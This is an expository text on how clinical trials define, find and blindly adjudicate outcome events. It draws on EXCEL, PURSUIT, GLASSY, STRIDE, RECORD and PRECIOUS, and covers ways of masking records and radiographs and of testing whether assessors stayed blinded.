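EXCEL compared stents with bypass surgery in 1905 patients with a narrowed left main coronary artery, which supplies a large part of the heart. The main endpoint combined death, stroke and heart attack, and an independent committee classified the events. Both procedures can injure heart muscle, which releases the enzyme CK-MB into the blood. The trial's leaders had to decide how much injury to count as a heart attack.

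Their protocol set the same threshold for both procedures. CK-MB had to exceed ten times the upper limit of normal, or five times with supporting evidence from an ECG, an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries) or other imaging. The more widely used Third Universal Definition accepts smaller rises but requires supporting evidence that the heart was short of blood, with different criteria for stenting and surgery. *Implications of Alternative Definitions of Peri-Procedural Myocardial Infarction After Coronary Revascularization* (Gregson, Stone and colleagues, 2020) applied both definitions to EXCEL. Healio's *Procedural MI rates during revascularization vary widely based on definition* (2020) reports a similar comparison of five definitions in SYNTAX, an earlier trial of stents and bypass surgery.

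| Trial | Definition of a heart attack around the procedure | Stents | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXCEL | EXCEL protocol | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| EXCEL | Third Universal | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| SYNTAX | SYNTAX protocol | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| SYNTAX | Fourth Universal | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| SYNTAX | ISCHEMIA trial | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| SYNTAX | EXCEL protocol, or that of a cardiology society (SCAI) | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In EXCEL, stents caused significantly fewer of these heart attacks than surgery under the protocol definition and significantly more under the Universal Definition. Cardiovascular News' *EXCEL analysis supports protocol definition of procedural myocardial infarction* reports that rates of the main endpoint were similar in the two arms under the protocol definition but higher with stents under the Universal Definition. Blinding does not affect this difference, because a committee member who applies the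 ten-times rule to a blood result will count the same patients with or without knowing who had surgery.

The EXCEL leadership (2019) argued that a definition requiring supporting evidence would miss heart attacks after surgery. Bandages interfere with an ECG, a patient on a ventilator cannot describe chest pain, and surgeons almost never order an angiogram after a bypass. A blinded person can judge an enzyme threshold more easily, because a laboratory measures enzyme levels on a fixed schedule in both arms.

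The best-known critic is David Taggart, a surgeon who chaired the trial's surgical committee and withdrew his name from the five-year paper. MDedge's *Is the tide turning on the ‘grubby’ affair of EXCEL* describes his view that surgeons handle the heart more during a bypass, so enzymes rise higher afterward even without a true heart attack. In Cleveland Clinic's *Final EXCEL results on revascularization choice in left main disease*, Bakaeen and Gaudino add that the protocol doubled the usual enzyme threshold for stents and left the surgical threshold unchanged. Enzyme levels can therefore be free of observer bias and still not be comparable between the two arms.

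Later deaths are a partial check on a definition, since a heart attack that matters should make death more likely, and by a similar amount after either procedure. In EXCEL, Gregson and colleagues found that heart attacks under the protocol definition roughly doubled the risk of cardiovascular death over five years, with no sign of a difference between the arms. Under the Universal Definition, they multiplied the risk by about 12 after surgery (4.84 to 29.47) but had no clear effect after stenting (1.14, 0.35 to 3.67). These results favour the leadership, but in SYNTAX, heart attacks under the EXCEL definition predicted death over ten years after stenting and not after surgery, as one would expect if many of the surgical ones were harmless enzyme rises.

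Neither definition is clearly fair to both procedures. Donald Cutlip, a cardiologist whose editorial Healio quotes, suggests that one definition may not fit both. He would require supporting evidence after surgery but rely on an enzyme threshold alone after stenting. The comparison would then depend on where trialists set that threshold, which he says is still debated.

The two sides also disagree about what the investigators should have published. The protocol listed heart attacks under the Universal Definition as a secondary outcome, but neither the three-year nor the five-year paper reported them. The leadership explained that the definition relies on another blood marker, troponin, which hospitals had measured in only a minority of patients. Taggart (2020), in *Response by David Taggart, MD, PhD to the EXCEL Statement*, replied that the Universal Definition allows CK-MB when troponin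 is missing. Gregson and colleagues later showed that this analysis was possible, using troponin where they had it (49.5% of patients) and CK-MB for the rest.

The leadership has a stronger case when it denies that the main definition changed during the trial. It says Taggart has withdrawn that charge, but Taggart maintains that leaving out the second definition was effectively a change.

### Composite endpoints and fixed definitions

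Trialists combine outcomes into a composite endpoint to get more events, so that the trial needs fewer patients. The most frequent component is often the one most open to judgement, and it can decide the result, as urgent procedures did in FAME 2. Investigators can replace such a component, but the new one may have its own weakness. NOBLE, another trial of stents and bypass surgery for left main disease, excluded heart attacks around the procedure but included repeat revascularization, which is also a treating doctor's decision. According to *Invasive Treatment of Left Main Coronary Artery Disease*, 28% of patients had an event with stents and 19% with surgery, though the difference came mainly from later heart attacks. Readers can check which component produced a difference only if the paper reports each one separately.

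Even death becomes a matter of judgement when a trial classifies it by cause. By five years, deaths in EXCEL were 3.1 percentage points more common with stents (0.2 to 6.1). The events committee attributed the excess mainly to cancer and infection, and the trial's leadership concluded that it was probably due to chance. Taggart countered that assigning a cause of death is unreliable and open to bias. Counting deaths from any cause avoids this problem but includes deaths unrelated to the treatment.

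Investigators need to fix the definition of their outcome before any data arrive. Kahan and Jairath analysed TRIGGER under eight definitions of further bleeding, varying whether symptoms were enough, whether bleeding that had never stopped counted, and whether the count ended at discharge or at 28 days. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23 (P < 0.001) to 0.94 (P = 0.89), and five of the eight results were statistically significant. A protocol that specified only "further bleeding" would have let the investigators pick any of them. A usable definition states what counts as an event, what evidence establishes it, who assesses that evidence and over what period. Kahan and Jairath suggest publishing in advance the code that will derive the outcome from the trial's database.

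EXCEL had fixed its main definition in advance, so the definition could not be chosen to suit the results, but critics could still object that it was unfair. When experts disagree about which of two definitions to use, investigators can commit to reporting the main endpoint under both. The ISCHEMIA trial, which compared an early invasive strategy with a conservative one in stable heart disease, planned from the start to analyse its results under two definitions of a heart attack.

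## Finding the cases for the committee to judge

In most open-label trials, the site investigators who choose the committee's cases know each patient's treatment. A blinded committee can reject an event that they wrongly report as a heart attack, but it never learns of a heart attack that they fail to report.

### What unequal reporting does to a result

Suppose the committee makes no mistakes, so it confirms every true event it receives and rejects every false one. The events it counts in each arm are then the true events multiplied by the share that investigators reported. The risk ratio is the proportion of treated patients who have an event divided by the proportion of control patients who do, so:

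observed risk ratio = true risk ratio × (reporting rate in the treated arm ÷ reporting rate in the control arm)

Suppose a treatment has no effect, and a trial of it has 1000 patients and 100 true events in each arm. If investigators report 80% of the events in the treated arm and 95% in the control arm, the committee confirms 80 and 95. The observed risk ratio is 0.84, so the useless treatment appears to prevent 16% of events. If the two reporting rates were swapped, the ratio would be 1.19 and the treatment would look harmful. As with misjudged outcomes, a larger trial only makes the error look more convincing. With 10,000 patients in each arm, the confidence interval around 0.84 runs from 0.77 to 0.92.

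Missing events does more damage when investigators miss a larger share in one arm than in the other, because this biases the risk ratio. If they report only 60% of events in both arms, the risk ratio is still correct, but the trial has fewer events and therefore less statistical power. The absolute benefit also looks smaller, since a treatment that cuts events from 100 to 80 per 1000 will seem to cut them from 60 to 48, preventing 12 events instead of 20. False reports waste the committee's time but do not bias the trial, because the committee rejects them.

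### Site reports, triggers or everyone

The cheapest procedure is to review only the events that site investigators report. Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues (2001), in *Disagreements between central clinical events committee and site investigator assessments*, point out that the committee's event rate then cannot exceed the investigators' rate. Any difference between the trial arms in how readily investigators report events also passes in full into the result. Comparisons of committees with investigators, such as the one by Cochrane reviewers, have to take account of how each trial found its cases.

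Trialists can add triggers, so that a fixed sign in the data, such as a raised laboratory value, sends a case for review whatever the investigator thinks. Suppose that triggers in the invented trial catch 80% of the events that investigators failed to report. The share of true events that reaches the committee rises from 80% to 96% in the treated arm and from 95% to 99% in the control arm, and the risk ratio moves from 0.84 to 0.97. This improvement depends on the trial collecting the underlying data equally in both arms. If doctors order the blood test only when they are worried about a patient, any bias in which patients they worry about will also affect which cases the trigger finds.

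Searching the trial database is a trigger that takes little work. *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes* describes nine studies of a diabetes drug in which staff searched the recorded side effects for terms that might indicate an unreported cardiovascular event. Monitors and committee members could also add cases they came across. Such a search finds events that a site recorded under another name but misses any that were never recorded.

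The most thorough option is to review the records of every participant. Investigators then no longer choose the cases, though they still write many of the records. The work grows with the number of patients, most of whom had no event. In AROMI, an open-label Danish trial of a faster way to rule out heart attacks, the committee received only selected suspected events. According to *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol*, Danish health registries and electronic records are complete enough to make a full review unnecessary.

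### What the triggers found in PURSUIT

PURSUIT tested eptifibatide, a drug that stops blood platelets from clumping, against placebo in 10,948 patients who had come to hospital with unstable angina or certain kinds of heart attack. The trial was double-blind, so investigators could not favour one arm by reporting selectively. Its data therefore show how many cases investigators miss without that bias.

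In *Systematic adjudication of myocardial infarction end-points in an international clinical trial*, Mahaffey, Harrington and colleagues describe how a computer program searched the trial database for raised cardiac enzymes, further episodes of poor blood flow to the heart, urgent procedures to restore it, and new heart attacks reported by the site. The program also picked out patients whose ECG had looked suspicious to a blinded core laboratory. If a patient had any one of these signs, staff assembled a folder on them, and two blinded physicians read it independently. The hospitals had collected nearly all the data, with results for the enzyme CK-MB missing for only 26 patients.

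The program flagged 5005 patients, 46% of the trial, and the committee confirmed a heart attack in 1415 of them. Site investigators had reported 599 of those heart attacks and another 167 that the committee rejected. These counts allow a rough comparison of the three procedures, assuming the committee would have reached the same verdicts under each.

| Procedure | Patients to review | Heart attacks confirmed | Reviews per additional heart attack |
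|---|---|---|---|
| Site reports only | 766 | 599 | 1.3 |
| Site reports and triggers | 5005 | 1415 | 5.2 |
| Every participant | 10,948 | At least 1415 | Unknown |

With two readers for each patient, triggers increased the number of readings from about 1500 to about 10,000. Reviewing every patient would have taken nearly 22,000 readings and probably found few more heart attacks, because the remaining patients had none of the signs the definition was based on. The triggers would have missed more heart attacks in a trial that tested its patients less regularly.

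Investigators missed 816 confirmed heart attacks even though they had the same written definition as the committee. According to Mahaffey and colleagues, a third of the 816 were rises in enzymes without symptoms or ECG changes, and a quarter followed bypass surgery. Many doctors dismiss small rises as "enzyme leaks", and the critics and leaders of EXCEL disagreed over the same issue. The missed heart attacks seem to have mattered. Between 30 days and six months, 5.4% of patients whose heart attack only the committee had recognized died, compared with 5.7% of those whose heart attack both had recognized and 2.1% of those in whom neither had recognized one. Patients whose enzymes rose may have been sicker to begin with, so the heart attacks need not have caused all the extra deaths.

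The extra cases also changed the apparent effect of the drug.

| Heart attacks at 30 days | Eptifibatide | Placebo | Relative reduction | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to site investigators | 6.2% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 0.002 |
| According to the committee | 12.6% | 13.6% | 7.4% | 0.137 |

The trial's main endpoint, death or heart attack, remained narrowly significant under the committee's count (14.2% against 15.7%, P = 0.042). The investigators' rate was 49% of the committee's with eptifibatide and 57% with placebo. The investigators did not know who had received the drug, so that knowledge cannot explain the gap. The gap could be due to chance, or eptifibatide may have prevented obvious heart attacks more often than silent ones, leaving a larger share of silent events for investigators to miss in the treated arm. Different reporting rates therefore do not prove bias. Mahaffey and colleagues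 concede that their definition may have counted too many small enzyme rises as heart attacks. After they removed 98 cases in which only some clinicians would have diagnosed a heart attack, the P value for heart attacks fell to 0.08.

### Adding a committee to an open-label trial

GLOBAL LEADERS compared two ways of preventing clots in 15,991 patients who had received stents. In the experimental arm, patients stopped aspirin early and stayed on a stronger drug, ticagrelor. The trial was open-label and, to save money, relied on site investigators' reports for nearly all its outcomes. A substudy called GLASSY added triggers and a blinded committee for the 7585 patients at the 20 hospitals that had recruited the most. Leonardi (2021), in *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Clinical Event Committee–Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY*, reports that covering the entire trial this way would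 have cost too much.

Researchers searched the trial's electronic forms for signs of heart attacks, strokes, bleeding, clots in stents and urgent repeat procedures. These searches and the investigators' reports produced 2636 triggers, of which 2592 had enough evidence for a verdict. The comparison of the committee's verdicts with the investigators' reports leaves out urgent procedures, which the two groups defined differently. Of the other events, the committee confirmed 1726 of the 1963 that investigators had reported and 377 of the 432 that they had not. Investigators had therefore missed 18% of the 2103 confirmed events, and about two-thirds of those they missed were bleeds.

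GLASSY's triggers required 1.1 reviews for each additional event, far fewer than PURSUIT's, but this figure leaves out the work of a cardiologist who first discarded the unreported cases that clearly could not qualify. Because one person decides which of these cases reach the committee, that person needs to be as blind as the committee. Otherwise, the screening can reintroduce the bias that the triggers are supposed to remove.

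If the overall reporting rate of 82% came from 77% in one arm and 87% in the other, a treatment with no effect would appear to have a risk ratio of 0.89. Leonardi found that the effects estimated from investigators' reports and from the committee's decisions were in the same direction for each type of event, with no significant difference between them. This is mildly reassuring about GLOBAL LEADERS, but the triggers came from forms the sites had filled in, and Leonardi suggests that smaller hospitals may have reported less accurately than busy ones.

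Leonardi also presents the investigators' accuracy as modest, at 59% to 77% depending on the event. That calculation includes only the triggers and leaves out the thousands of patients in whom neither the investigators nor the search found anything, most of whom presumably had no event. The 18% that investigators missed is more informative for anyone deciding whether to pay for triggers.

Leonardi cites a study by Guimarães and colleagues that tested a cheaper source of cases, the bills that hospitals send to insurers. One-year rates of heart attack, stroke and bleeding were lower when based on the bills than when based on physician adjudication.

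### When a nurse can turn an injury into an endpoint

STRIDE tested a programme to prevent serious fall injuries in 5451 people aged 70 or over at 86 medical practices in the United States. The researchers randomized whole practices, and in those assigned to the programme, a nurse worked with patients to reduce their risk of falling. The main outcome was originally any fall injury that led to medical attention, which was supposed to show that the injury was serious.

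Greene, Peduzzi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Estimation of ascertainment bias and its effect on power in clinical trials* how the nurses could distort this outcome. A nurse who heard about a bruised hip might tell the patient to see a doctor, and the injury would then count when it otherwise would not have. Patients in the control practices had no such nurse. A blinded committee could not correct the imbalance, because the fall and the visit had both happened. It also could not review injuries that had not led to a visit, because they had left no medical records. The likely result was extra recorded events in the programme's arm, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

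The researchers estimated the bias from the patients' own accounts, which included injuries that no doctor had seen. They looked at injuries such as sprains, bruises and blows to the head that had not led to a night in hospital. Patients had received medical attention for 253 of 866 such injuries (29.2%) in the control arm and 263 of 789 (33.3%) in the programme's arm. The ratio of these percentages is 1.14, so the nurses appeared to have inflated the number of these events by 14%. Injuries open to this bias made up 43% of first events in the control arm, so the programme's arm had an estimated 6% too many events overall (14% of 43% is about 6%).

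If the programme really reduced the hazard of a serious injury by a fifth, a hazard ratio of 0.80, an inflation of 6% would make it look like 0.86. Greene and colleagues compared two ways of proceeding:

| Outcome | Expected events | Hazard ratio the trial would see | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fall injury with medical attention | 1292 | 0.86 | 78% |
| Only injuries that a nurse could hardly influence | 802 | 0.80 | 88% |

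STRIDE adopted the narrower outcome. *Protocol for serious fall injury adjudication* defines it as a fall that led to medical attention for a fracture (except certain fractures of the spine), a dislocated joint or a cut that needed closing. Other injuries counted only if the patient spent a night in hospital. TRIGGER had handled doubtful bleeds similarly, by requiring evidence that depended less on the staff's suspicions. The gain from removing the bias outweighed the loss of so many events, which would normally weaken a trial. The narrower outcome was the better choice as long as the count of minor injuries was inflated by more than about 9%.

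The evidence of bias was weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.14 ran from 0.98 to 1.30 and so included no bias. If there was none, the original outcome would have given the trial more power. The method also assumes that the programme prevented minor and serious injuries in equal proportion. If the programme made falls less severe, fewer of the minor injuries would have needed a doctor, which would have hidden some of the nurses' influence. Some would also have been hidden if talking to a nurse helped patients remember more bruises when researchers asked about them.

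The ratio does not indicate whether the programme works, so an unblinded statistician could calculate it during the trial and show it to an advisory committee that did not know the results by arm. The committee could then choose the outcome without knowing which one favoured the programme.

### The dispute over RECORD

A pooled analysis of 42 trials found that patients taking rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, had 43% higher odds of a heart attack (confidence interval 3% to 98%). GSK's main evidence to the contrary was RECORD, an open-label trial in 4447 patients that compared adding rosiglitazone to a standard drug with combining two standard drugs. A blinded committee adjudicated the trial's cardiovascular events. After an average of 5.5 years, *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports, the hazard ratio was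 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) for cardiovascular death or admission to hospital and 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) for heart attacks. There were too few heart attacks to settle the question.

GSK submitted the data to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 2009. Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader at the agency, examined 549 case report forms, on which sites record what happens to each patient. Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested* reports that he found missing endpoints, missing information and verdicts he disagreed with, and that these problems favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. He blamed the open-label design and said he would have rejected it if asked beforehand. Medical Xpress' *Diabetes drug Avandia gets new setback ahead of US decision* (2010) adds that he thought the evidence pointed to a higher risk of heart attacks.

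A trial would produce a four-to-one ratio if investigators were slower to report trouble in patients taking the new drug. The same ratio would also be likely if the person looking for problems knew the assignments and expected the drug to be harmful. To find out which had happened, blinded reviewers had to go through the records again. FDA officials asked GSK to commission such a review. According to MDedge, FDA official Joshua Sharfstein told reporters that its purpose was to find events at the sites that "might have not been properly referred" to the committee. The agency restricted the drug in the meantime.

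The Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out the readjudication. Duke Health (2013) announced in June that the results showed no increase in cardiovascular risk. Preston Dunnmon, an FDA medical reviewer, judged the work comprehensive. According to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*, he concluded that Duke had found only a few additional events, that they did not change the original result, and that there was no convincing evidence of manipulation.

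Critics replied that Duke, like the original committee, could judge only the files it was given. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist who had long warned about the drug, told NEJM (2013) that Duke depended on GSK for those files while GSK was facing lawsuits over rosiglitazone. BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013) reports Marciniak's view that GSK might have withheld data from Duke and that the FDA should have sent the files itself.

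According to the reporting-rate formula, if rosiglitazone really raised the risk of a heart attack by 43% and unequal reporting was the only reason RECORD found 14%, the share of heart attacks that sites reported must have been only 80% as high in the rosiglitazone arm as in the other arm. Duke found few additional events, which makes a gap of that size unlikely among heart attacks that left some trace in the files but is little evidence about those that left none. The critics' argument could also hold with less bias than this, because the confidence interval around RECORD's estimate of 1.14 already includes 1.43.

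Readjudication can't recover the result of a test that a doctor never ordered. One FDA reviewer, quoted by NEJM (2013), praised Duke's analysis of deaths but argued that the open-label design remained a problem for finding other events, and that no later analysis could fix it. This seems right. Records of deaths are hard to lose, so the review could be fairly conclusive about mortality. For heart attacks, it could show only that the sites had left few recorded cases unreported. RECORD's main endpoint also included hospital admissions, and the doctors who decided on them knew which treatment the patient was receiving.

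At the FDA's advisory meeting in June 2013, panel members agreed that the original and the new results were consistent. Healio (2013) reports that 13 voted to modify the restrictions on rosiglitazone, seven to remove them, five to keep them as they were and one to withdraw the drug. In November the FDA lifted the limits on prescribing and dispensing, citing both the trial and Duke's re-evaluation (*Avandia FDA Alerts*, 2013). The agency ended the remaining safety programme in December 2015.

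### Cancer trials in which the scans stop

Cancer trials often measure how long patients live before their tumour grows by a set amount, which is called progression. In an open-label trial, the treating doctor reads each scan knowing which drug the patient is taking. A blinded central reader may later read the same scans. The central reader receives scans from every patient but can still miss cases. When the treating doctor sees progression, the patient usually changes treatment and the trial's scans may stop. If they do, and the central reader thinks the tumour had not yet grown enough, there is no later scan to show when it did.

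In a hypothetical trial of an ineffective drug, each arm has 100 patients, and tumours grow at the same rate in both arms. By the central reader's criteria, 12 patients in each arm have progressed at the first scan and another 24 will have progressed by the second. Doctors treating the control arm expect their patients to do badly, and at the first scan they also declare progression in 8 of those 24, one scan too early.

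| | Drug | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Progression at the first scan, according to the central reader | 12 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Scans stopped although the central reader saw no progression | 0 | 8 |
| Progression at the second scan, according to the central reader | 24 of 88 | 16 of 80 |
| Estimated share without progression after two scans | 64% | 70% |

The standard analysis drops the 8 patients after their last scan and assumes that they were as likely to progress as the 80 who stayed. In the control arm, it therefore multiplies the 88% without progression at the first scan by the 80% of remaining patients without it at the second, which gives 70%. The true figure is 64%, because all 8 were about to progress, so central reading makes a useless drug look harmful. The treating doctors' readings make it look helpful, because they record progression too early in 8 control patients. If nothing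 else is wrong, the true effect lies between the two estimates.

Trialists can prevent this by continuing the scans on a fixed schedule until the central reader also finds progression, or by having the central reader confirm each case within days, before the treatment changes. Both are difficult, because a patient whose doctor believes the tumour is growing will not want to wait, and once another treatment begins, later scans no longer measure the effect of the first. Trialists can at least report how often, in each arm, the doctor declared progression without the central reader's agreement. If that happened much more often in the control arm, the central result probably makes the drug look worse than it is.

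## Removing signs of the treatment from the records and checking that it worked

After someone identifies a possible event, the trial's staff collect the patient's records into a dossier for the committee. Most of these records were written by people who knew the treatment and had no reason to hide it from one another. Staff have to remove signs of the treatment while leaving enough information for the committee to judge the case.

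### Preparing the dossier

In STRIDE, the fall prevention trial, a nurse who did not know the assignments did most of this work. According to the *Protocol for serious fall injury adjudication*, the nurse compared the patient's own report with administrative data and medical records, asked the sites for anything missing, and wrote a single account of the fall. A blinded geriatrician discussed ambiguous cases with the nurse twice a week and checked that each account had enough detail for the committee.

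In STRIDE, a blinded nurse could prepare the hospital records because the programme left few traces in them. In a trial of surgery, whoever prepares the records will learn which treatment the patient received, so that person should delete text but not summarize it. A second person who has not seen the originals can then check the redacted records for remaining clues.

*Adjudication of a primary trial outcome* describes the dossier given to the committee that judges bleeding in the gut in a large trial. The dossier contains the hospital's form describing the bleed, doctors' and nurses' notes from those days, test results, and reports of transfusions and other treatments for the bleed. Staff leave out the forms on allocation, doses dispensed and other outcomes. In an open-label trial, they would also have to read the notes line by line, because a nurse may have written down the name of the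 trial drug.

The table shows how staff might mask a possible stroke in a trial of surgery like CREST-2.

| Record | What gives the treatment away | What the committee needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug chart | Changes in clot-preventing drugs around an operation | Usually nothing |
| Operation note | The operation | When symptoms began, if they began in hospital |
| Clinic letter | A remark about the wound | The symptoms and how long they lasted |
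| Dates | A planned admission soon after randomization | The time between the first symptom and the scan |
| Brain scan | Usually nothing | All of it |

Staff can replace the dates with days counted from the first symptom. CREST-2 counted only some kinds of stroke after the first 44 days, so somebody has to know when the stroke happened. The statistician can have that information and apply the rule after the committee has decided what kind of stroke it was.

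Deleting mentions of the treatment from a patient's records does not always hide it. *One-step laparoscopic cholecystectomy with common bile duct exploration and stone extraction* is the protocol of a trial comparing one operation with two procedures for clearing gallstones. Staff remove every phrase related to the intervention before three experts read 90 days of each patient's chart. But a chart that still shows two anaesthetics on different days reveals the treatment. The deletions can also be a clue if only the surgical patients' files have blacked-out paragraphs. Some trials accept that clues will remain. In AROMI, the Danish heart attack trial, the committee sees full files from the cardiac departments, and according to the protocol, the allocation will sometimes be obvious.

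Keeping the treatment out of the record is easier than removing it later. In *PHaLIR*, a trial of whether a mesh prevents hernias after stoma closure, surgeons write in the operation note only that they closed the abdominal wall according to the assigned arm. They record the method on a separate page, which the hospital keeps in a locker until the study ends. In *EnROL*, which compares keyhole with conventional bowel surgery, hospitals seal any record of the allocation in an envelope inside the patient's notes, where a doctor can still find it in an emergency. The length of an operation can also be a clue. *Challenges of conducting a randomised placebo-controlled trial of spinal surgery* describes a trial in which surgeons wait before closing a placebo patient's wound, so that the real and placebo operations take about as long.

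Heavy masking can also leave the committee without enough information to decide. In a Korean trial of stents for leg arteries, the committee specifies at the start the minimum data it needs to classify an event, according to *Efficacy of two different self-expanding nitinol stents for atherosclerotic femoropopliteal arterial disease*. The people doing the masking could also use such a list to see what they must not delete.

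### When the evidence shows the treatment

Signs of the treatment cannot always be removed from the evidence. *Robot-assisted partial knee replacement versus standard total knee replacement (RoboKnees)* says that the independent assessor of its radiographs cannot be blinded, because the images show whether the surgeon replaced part of the knee or all of it.

Altering a radiograph can sometimes hide the implant and leave the bone visible. Karanicolas, Bhandari and colleagues (2009), in *Radiographs of hip fractures were digitally altered to mask surgeons*, tested three ways of doing this on radiographs of hips repaired with one of two kinds of screw. Fifty surgeons each looked at 32 radiographs altered by each technique, guessed which screw the patient had, and rated how well the broken bone was lined up.

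| Technique | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "Don't know" | Share of guesses that were correct | Much harder to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 14.9% | 12.8% | 72.3% | 54% | 28.0% |
| Subtraction | 26.9% | 24.7% | 48.4% | 52% | 9.7% |
| Overlay | 22.1% | 25.1% | 52.8% | 47% | 6.9% |

Surgeons who guessed were right about half the time, as expected by chance. The number of wrong guesses was calculated by subtracting the published figures from the total. Surgeons also agreed with one another about the bone almost as well on altered radiographs as on unaltered ones (an intraclass correlation of 0.55 to 0.57, against 0.60). Blackout drew the most "don't know" answers but made more than a quarter of the images much harder to rate, so Overlay looks like the better choice.

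Slobogean, Soswa and colleagues (2017), in *Digital blinding of radiographs to mask allocation in a randomized control trial*, had similar success with fractures of the thigh bone. Observers could nearly always identify the screws on ordinary radiographs but could not identify them on masked ones. Masking did not cause the observers' poor agreement, since their kappa was 0.38 with masking and 0.35 without, where 1 is perfect agreement.

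Both studies assessed the bone rather than the implant. If the outcome is whether an implant has come loose, hiding the implant removes the evidence assessors need, so the trial must use a different outcome or accept an unblinded reading.

Scars are easier to hide, at least for a few days. *Study protocol for VIdeo assisted thoracoscopic lobectomy versus conventional Open LobEcTomy* describes a trial of keyhole and open lung surgery in which every patient leaves the operating theatre with the same large dressings. These cover both the real incisions and the places where the other operation would have left them. After three days, a nurse who takes no part in follow-up changes the dressings and cleans all of those sites, whether or not they were cut. *Sutures versus staples for wound closure in orthopaedic surgery* describes a trial in which patients wear long sleeves or trousers when they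 see the assessor.

When the outcome is the wound itself, clothing can't cover it, but someone else can judge a photograph. In a trial of dressings for children's skin grafts (*Prospective randomised controlled trial of Algisite™ M, Cuticerin™, and Sorbact®*), three surgeons scored photographs of the wounds, but they occasionally recognized their own patients or saw the imprint of a particular dressing in the skin. Surgeons from another hospital would not have recognized the patients, but they could still have seen the imprints.

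Many trials have not tried even the simple methods. In *Blinding of outcomes in trials of orthopaedic trauma*, Karanicolas, Bhandari and Taromi reviewed trials of orthopaedic injuries from 1995 to 2004 and found that fewer than 10% reported blinded assessors. Using independent assessors, covering incisions and masking radiographs would have made blinding feasible for 89% of the assessors who examined patients and 89% of those who read radiographs.

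### When the patient can give the treatment away

Staff can edit a dossier before anyone judges it, but an assessor who interviews a patient hears whatever the patient says. Of the 44 trials of psychological treatments in O'Keeffe's review that reported blinding their assessors, only 27 (61%) gave any details of how they did it. Their methods fell into six groups.

| What the trials did | Trials (of 27) | Example |
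|---|---|---|
| Discouraged participants from revealing their treatment | 16 | Reminding them before each interview |
| Tracked unblinding or tested the blind | 12 | Asking assessors to record each disclosure |
| Replaced assessors who found out | 11 | Sending a different assessor to the next interview |
| Controlled talk within the team | 9 | Asking assessors to leave before a meeting turns to treatment |
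| Separated blinded and unblinded jobs | 8 | Having an unblinded colleague tell participants their assignment |
| Restricted records | 6 | Keeping assessors out of the clinical notes |

Eleven of the 27 reported only one kind of method, and two reported all six. Some may have used more methods than they reported, since O'Keeffe read only the main reports and their supplements. Her counts don't show which methods work, and she calls for studies that compare them.

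Reminding participants is popular because it requires almost no resources, but it does little when answering the assessor's questions reveals the treatment. A questionnaire about the patient's relationship with the therapist makes sense only for patients who have a therapist. Questions about the use of health services, which trials ask to work out costs, can also reveal the treatment. O'Keeffe suggests having an unblinded colleague ask these questions or putting them online. If the control patients are on a waiting list, an assessor who sees a patient arrive for therapy also knows which arm that patient is in. One team that O'Keeffe praises took this into account when booking rooms.

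### Recorded interviews in PRECIOUS

A recording lets one person conduct the interview and another judge it. PRECIOUS was an open-label trial of three drugs, given for four days after a stroke to prevent complications in patients aged 66 or over. Sluis, de Jonge and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, describe how it measured disability. After 90 days, a local investigator interviewed each surviving patient or a caregiver on video and gave a score on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no disability to 5 for the most severe, with 6 for death. Three blinded adjudicators then scored the video independently, and the median of their scores was the trial's main outcome. The adjudicators came from the patient's own country because they had to understand the language. (MR CLEAN, an earlier stroke trial, gave its committee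 a written report of each interview with the treatment left out.)

The method was practical even with 1471 patients in nine countries. The adjudicators scored recordings for 98% of the survivors. Their median score matched the local investigator's in 74% of the patients who had both. But the three adjudicators all agreed on only 55%, so much of the disagreement with the local investigators probably arose because the scale is hard to apply.

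None of the drugs had a clear effect, whether the scoring was local or central. When Sluis and colleagues used the full scale, the local and central odds ratios differed by no more than 0.04. The gaps were larger when they compared patients who were dead or dependent on others with the rest.

| Drug | Local scores | Central scores | Local divided by central (ROR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceftriaxone | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.18) | 0.91 (0.64 to 1.29) | 0.91 |
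| Metoclopramide | 0.73 (0.54 to 1.00) | 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14) | 0.87 |
| Paracetamol | 1.19 (0.88 to 1.61) | 1.15 (0.85 to 1.55) | 1.03 |

Two of the three ratios differ in the direction observer bias would produce, and with the local scores metoclopramide came close to a significant benefit, but chance could easily explain this. Sluis and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether central scoring makes it easier to detect a drug that works, because none of these drugs worked. They mention REVASCAT, a trial of removing clots from the brain, where local scores gave a slightly larger benefit than central ones (odds ratios of 1.93 and 1.71, where higher is better), but that trial was small.

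They also say that the recordings ensured blinding, which goes too far, because a patient can mention the treatment on video and no test was reported of whether the adjudicators could guess it. PRECIOUS was probably an easy case, since patients have little to say about four days of medication three months later. Patients who have had surgery may have a lot to say about it.

### Asking assessors to guess

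Trialists can test the blind by asking assessors which treatment they think each patient received. The usual way to score the answers is an index that the statistician Heejung Bang and her colleagues proposed in 2004. It treats each arm separately:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all responses, including "don't know"

The index is 1 if every guess is correct, 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every guess is wrong. Two invented trials with 100 patients in each arm show how a single arm's index can mislead.

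| | Guessed surgery | Guessed tablets | "Don't know" | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, surgery arm | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Trial 1, tablet arm | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Trial 2, surgery arm | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Trial 2, tablet arm | 60 | 20 | 20 | −0.40 |

In the first trial, the assessors can often tell which treatment a patient had. In the second, they guess "surgery" for most patients in both arms, so their guesses are unrelated to the treatment the patient had.

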